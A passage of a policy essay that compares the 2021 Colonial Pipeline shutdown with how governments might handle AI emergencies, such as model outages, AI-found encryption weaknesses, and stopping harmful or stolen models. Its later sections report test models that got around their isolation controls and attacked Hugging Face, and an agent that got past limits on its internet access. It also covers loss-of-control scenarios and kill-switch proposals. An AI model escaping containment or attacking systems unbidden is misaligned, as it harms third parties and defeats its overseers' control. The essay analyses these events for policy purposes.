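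The better argument for the measures is that nobody knew how long the shutdown would last. For days, Colonial didn't know whether its control system was safe. On 12 May the company was aiming to restore full service by the end of the week, but Buttigieg said the government was "not taking any chances". If Colonial had found malware in the control system that day, officials who had waited to act would have lost most of a week.

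Precautionary measures are worth taking if they do little harm and would help when needed. The harm here was probably small, though not zero. Longer driving hours can lead to crashes by tired drivers, and the fuel waivers allowed dirtier gasoline. Aldy found that waiving the rules on reformulated gasoline had no meaningful effect on ozone but seemed to raise fine-particle pollution by about 20% over two months. If that is right, the waivers did more harm relative to their benefits than EPA suggested. He called for more work on the estimate, which is surprisingly large given that transport produces only about 10% of the country's fine-particle emissions.

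In a long shutdown, the benefit of the measures would have depended mainly on ships. Replacing all the gasoline on Line 1 would take nearly five typical tanker cargoes a day. With a two-week round trip, that would require about 65 tankers, more than there are in the entire American ocean-going fleet. Foreign ships would have been very useful if the ports could unload them.

Experience in 2026 suggests that those ships would have come. Grabow (2026) reports in *The Jones Act Waiver by the Numbers* that on numerous domestic routes, tankers using that year's waiver delivered more energy cargoes in months than American ships had in years. The head of a trade group for American vessel operators replies that drivers saved less than a penny a gallon (Carpenter, 2026, *America's Maritime Future is Worth More Than a Penny at the Pump*). Both could be right, because moving fuel between American ports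 has little effect on the national price but could greatly help a region that has lost its main pipeline.

As insurance, the measures came in the wrong order. Truck drivers can use longer hours the same day, but a tanker needs about a week to reach New York, so the government should have decided first whether to allow foreign ships. It approved the first one on the day the pipeline restarted. Part of the delay was outside the government's control, because companies had made no requests by 10 May and the law required a check for American ships. But MARAD could have begun its survey on 8 May instead of 11 May.

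The insurance argument also applies only while the length of the shutdown is unknown. It supports the relief issued up to 12 May, but not EPA's third fuel waiver on 28 May or FMCSA's extension on 4 June. By then Colonial had been running normally for more than a week, so the agencies needed evidence of continuing local shortages.

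## Which AI emergencies could be handled by managing consequences?

Managing consequences could work when a company takes a widely used AI model offline, because its customers then face a shortage that other models can partly cover. It could also work, over months or years, when an AI company discovers a weakness in systems that other people run. It would not be enough if a model was still doing damage, because someone would also have to stop the model, and that would require a government order if the company refused. If thieves had copied the model, an order to the company would achieve little, and the government would have to manage the consequences even if it was unprepared.

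These judgments rest on an analogy with Colonial and are not established findings. A pipeline is much simpler than an AI model, but the analogy shows what the government relied on in 2021, mostly without having to think about it.

### What made the approach workable in 2021

Stopping the pipeline ended the danger, because attackers could do little with its controls while it was shut down. The public then faced a gasoline shortage, which others could partly relieve with trucks, barges and imports.

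Colonial also wanted to restart, so officials did not have to deal with a reluctant company. A few days' delay was tolerable, and laws allowing waivers already existed, so nobody had to draft them during the shortage.

The waiver laws were probably the least important of these conditions, because the measures eased the shortage only a little. The most important was that Colonial could safely stop the pipeline. If Colonial had been pumping gasoline through a burst pipe and refusing to stop, longer shifts for truck drivers would not have stopped the leak.

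| Condition in 2021 | Model withdrawn or offline | Weakness that others must patch | Model still causing harm | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system ended the danger | Usually | No, the weakness remains | Yes, if somebody stops it | No, the thief's copy still runs |
| The harm was a shortage with partial substitutes | Yes | Partly, if a replacement exists | No | No |
| The company wanted what the public wanted | Usually | Mostly | Perhaps not | Yes, but it has lost control |
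| Days were enough | For most users | No, repairs can take years | Perhaps not | No |
| Relief laws already existed | A few | Few, so agencies mostly advise | Relief would not stop the harm | Relief would not stop the harm |

### When a model goes offline

The government caused the nearest thing to a real test in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was using export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The administration lifted the controls nearly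 three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July (Addington, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, 2026).

The restriction controlled the operator, but it also gave customers a 19-day outage, almost four times as long as Colonial's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that it brought uncertainty and disruption to customers everywhere. Most of them could probably bear it because comparable models from other companies stayed available. The Foreign Policy In Focus article argues that these alternatives also made the restriction hard to sustain, though the new safeguards explain the reversal at least as well.

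June was a mild test, because these were Anthropic's latest models and few customers can have depended on them for long. Losing a model that people had built their work around would be much harder.

#### A worked example

Suppose a company discovers that its most popular model has been leaking customers' data. It takes the model offline on a Monday morning and expects the fix to take a week. The shutdown stops the leak, and the company badly wants to restore service. The customers in this table are invented to illustrate the kinds of help that might be possible.

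| Who depends on the model | What could substitute | What officials might relax |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital that uses it to draft doctors' notes | Another company's model, or doctors typing | Privacy paperwork for a new supplier |
| A state office that uses it to sort benefit claims | Staff on overtime, or a rival model | Purchasing and security approvals, and deadlines for claimants |
| A bank that uses it to flag suspicious payments | Older software and human reviewers | Some of the testing that examiners expect before a bank changes models |
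| A software company whose AI agents write its code | A rival model, or an open one on rented computers | Probably nothing |

The hospital's case has a good precedent. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the federal health department announced that it would not penalize doctors who saw patients over ordinary video-calling apps that didn't meet its privacy rules. The department left the rules in force but chose not to enforce them, much as PHMSA did for Colonial's workers. A similar notice could let a hospital switch models on Monday afternoon and finish the contract later.

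Some rules should stay in force during an emergency. A model that suggests drug doses should be tested before anyone relies on it, even if the old model is unavailable for a week. FMCSA similarly kept the licence requirements for tanker drivers during the 2021 shutdown.

#### Would the other models have room?

Computing capacity may limit rivals' ability to take over a failed AI company's work more than any rule does. Suppose the failed company handled 40% of all the work that customers give to AI models, and its rivals handled the other 60% using 85% of their capacity. At full capacity, the rivals could handle 60 ÷ 0.85, or about 71% of the original total. They could therefore take on about 11 of the missing 40 percentage points, a little over a quarter. The Southeast had the same problem in 2021 because its second pipeline normally ran nearly full.

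Those percentages are made up, but AI companies can run short of capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. A company in that position could not absorb a large rival's customers overnight.

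Somebody would then have to decide which customers to serve first. The rivals might put hospitals ahead of recreational users on their own, as Colonial gave priority to markets that were short of fuel. If they didn't, the president could try to use the Defense Production Act to make them. That would still count as managing consequences because it leaves the failed company alone, although it would be intrusive for the rivals.

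Waivers would probably help less in an AI outage than they did with gasoline. In 2021 a terminal in Norfolk could have a tank of fuel that it was illegal to sell in the city. Few AI customers would have a substitute they were legally barred from using. A software company can't switch because its engineers haven't tested the other model, and a waiver can't fix that. So most of the useful work has to be done before the outage: signing a contract with a second supplier, doing a trial run every few months, and setting up a way for staff to do the essential tasks by hand.

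Officials would also need to know who had been cut off. During the Colonial shutdown they had EIA's weekly fuel survey, though it was slow and coarse. If an AI model were shut down, they would probably have to start with phone calls to the company and customers' posts online.

### When other people have to patch a weakness

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat to that encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

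Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

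Here the agencies managed consequences by advising the owners of vulnerable systems, and they announced no order to either company. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. The agency suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

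It's less clear how voluntary Anthropic and OpenAI's silence was. They describe a consultation, and they had obvious reasons of their own not to publish instructions for attackers. But Anthropic had lost two models because of a government letter six months earlier, and that experience would make a company hesitate to publish against official advice.

Two of the conditions from 2021 were missing. Turning off the models that found the weaknesses would not have removed the weaknesses, which had always been in the mathematics and which another laboratory could find. A few days were also far too little time. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Both companies are rich and know exactly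 what is wrong, yet they need about six months, so a county hospital will need much longer.

Some of the harm also can't be undone. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. New encryption can't protect a message that somebody has already copied.

The secrecy also caused confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. Anthropic had just published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, and outsiders could not tell at first whether the agencies' warnings referred to that work. The joint statement clarified that the two were unrelated.

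In May 2021, the White House also told the public only part of what it knew. The government has a better excuse this time, because a fuller account of these weaknesses could have helped attackers use them.

Most of the weaknesses that AI finds will be more ordinary, such as a bug that a software company can fix with an update, and managing consequences suits these well. According to Just Security, the June order set up an "AI security clearinghouse", in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily work together on software flaws and how to repair them. The difficulty is doing this quickly enough. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

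OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments go beyond voluntary help and require AI developers, the firms that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for putting advanced AI in defenders' hands, which would presumably mean more customers for OpenAI. The proposal is still sensible, because an update protects nobody until someone installs it, and a small water utility has little reason to hurry unless a regulator asks it to.

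### When a model goes on causing harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their hacking ability. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI telling them to.

If a model like that were still active in other people's networks, officials could help each victim clean up, but the model could break in again the next day. Whoever runs the model would have to switch it off.

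OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. By comparison, Colonial's control room took about 15 minutes to stop the pipeline. But someone must first give the order, and at present that is normally the company.

On 25 September OpenAI announced a voluntary pause in training and evaluating its latest models, five days after an agent in a test environment had got around the limits on its internet access. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The pause was neither kind of government action, because OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, as Colonial had. ChatGPT and the service for outside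 developers kept running, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (2026), so officials had no shortage to relieve.

A voluntary pause protects the public only while the company agrees that something is wrong. Colonial lost money while its pipeline was shut, so its interests matched the public's. If an AI company's model earns money while harming strangers, the company's interests conflict with the public's because it would lose money by pausing the model. Its wish to keep the model running, or to restart it early, adds to the danger.

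#### If someone steals the model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

If an AI model were stolen, ordering the victim to shut down its own copy would cut off its customers and leave the thieves' copy running. The government could try to arrest the thieves or persuade the data centre hosting the stolen copy to cut it off. If those attempts failed, the government could only protect the likely targets.

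Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly separates cases where regaining control of an escaped AI system would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be impossible. The impossible cases call for immediate investment in resilience, to restrict what the AI can attack. This is a form of managing consequences, but under far worse conditions than in 2021. Tanker trucks can be sent after a pipeline stops, but most of this resilience would have to be in place beforehand, because a power company can't rebuild its network during an attack.

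### Who could order a model to stop?

The European Union has the clearest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). These powers let the Commission control the operator, but perhaps not in a case like the Hugging Face one, because some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web reported in October. Restricting a model's access to the EU market also wouldn't shut it down in California.

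The position in the United States is less clear. An executive order of 2 June stated that it created no "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement for new models. The letter to Anthropic came ten days later. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the letter's use of export controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

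Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI formally made that choice itself, but the request came close to government control because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It finished a voluntary framework for such releases in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

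In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior administration official said Anthropic had brought the June export control order on itself by how it responded to concerns about vulnerabilities. Transformer's article called the decision entirely arbitrary. The decision seems to have followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, and it was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold for danger.

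Both could be partly right. If officials believed the danger was real, they had few other tools, because Congress had given them no law for the purpose. That is a fair defence of the order and an even better argument for passing a law. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites the episode as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system.

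#### Proposals in Congress

On 23 July, days after the Hugging Face disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026).

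That definition fits the Hugging Face incident well but misuse less well, because a criminal might do enormous damage with a model that was working as its developer intended. The switch also wouldn't work on a stolen copy.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

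#### Objections

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power. It would rather have companies share new models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, a few weeks before release so that the government can prepare through existing channels. The Center for American Progress wants a new power but has a similar fear. It points out that under secret rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's.

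Regulating model weights also raises a free-speech problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. An American order also would not restrict a model that anyone can download from a Chinese laboratory. The White House framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

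The worry about political abuse is serious, especially given the administration's other quarrels with Anthropic. But early sharing only helps before release, so it doesn't settle what to do when a released model is doing damage and its maker disagrees. In that case, letting the government halt one model for a few days, with a judge reviewing the reasons soon afterwards, seems much safer than stretching export law again. Even if foreign models make it doubtful that such a power could keep a capability out of the world, that is little reason to let an American company's model go on breaking into American networks.

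The White House may have little interest in any of this. In September, the week OpenAI announced its pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### What do emergency planners propose?

Much of the planning literature starts from the worst cases. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. Their recommendations include better protection for model weights and algorithmic techniques, stronger safety cultures, and systems that are secure by design. All of these would make an emergency less likely. Protecting the weights matters most here, because neither approach works well if they are stolen.

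Others deal with the government's own readiness. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how federal agencies could detect urgent AI threats and prepare response plans, borrowing from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that there is too much uncertainty to plan for one scenario, so policymakers should focus on awareness and responding quickly. RAND has been running exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis and recommend what to do.

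The February 2025 version of China's general emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to write a plan for AI incidents, though it is not such a plan itself.

The effectiveness of the various legal and policy measures remains uncertain, so Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted a panel of 24 American experts to identify the most promising ones.

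Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, comes closest to the Colonial approach. Jackson expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as autonomous agents spread through the economy, and argues for making resilience and risk management a core part of national AI strategy. If that is right, the emergency officials face most often will be fairly ordinary, such as a popular model going down for a week. Planning for that resembles the Energy Department's playbook for fuel shortages more than a war game. Agencies could work out which rules they would relax, draft the notices and keep a list of companies with spare computing capacity.

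### Does cushioning the harm take pressure off the company?

The Colonial shutdown gives little support to the common worry that companies have less reason to prevent disasters if the government repairs the damage each time. This is because the relief was small and the company kept losing business until it reopened.

In an AI outage, helping customers might instead increase the pressure to restart. If the government helps a hospital switch to a competitor's model, the hospital may not come back. A company that could lose thousands of customers this way will want its model running again very soon, perhaps too soon.

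The worry is more convincing when applied to preparation before an emergency. A hospital that expects officials to find it another model has less reason to pay for a backup. Refiners made a similar complaint about EPA's yearly E15 waivers.

It is also convincing when the victims have no relationship with the company. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that test, so it could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. In such cases, much of the pressure on the company comes from public anger and the threat of regulation, and a government that quietly cleans up will reduce both. The remedy is to bill the company for the cleanup, not to deny victims help in order to discipline the developer.

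Control does put pressure on companies in a way that managing consequences cannot. Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards before it got its models back. The safeguards may or may not have been worth 19 days of disruption, but advice alone might not have produced them.

### Do officials know enough to take control?

In 2021 the government depended on Colonial and its consultants to learn whether the pipeline was safe to run. The government would probably find it even harder to learn whether an AI system was safe. Even OpenAI, whose own staff were watching, did not keep its models inside their test environment.

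The June letter, for example, covered foreign nationals but led to a shutdown for everyone. Commerce may not have known that Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, in which case it didn't know how large an outage it was ordering. If it did know, the letter was really an order to withdraw the models, and Commerce should have written and defended it as one.

This argument is strong against officials running an AI system or ordering a company to switch one back on, but weaker against ordering a company to stop one. An official can see that a model should be stopped from breaking into networks without understanding why it is doing so. But stopping the model can also do harm if a hospital or a power company relies on it. So officials most need to know about the model's customers, and that information is easier to collect in advance than an understanding of the model.

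The government's lack of expertise becomes a problem at restart, because someone has to judge whether the fault is gone. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Evaluators in that position could give the government an opinion from someone who works for neither the company nor its contractors, which it lacked in 2021. But they are there at OpenAI's invitation, and officials could not count on that invitation lasting through a dispute. Without independent access, officials might be able to stop a model in an afternoon and then spend weeks relying on the company to tell them whether it was safe to turn back on.
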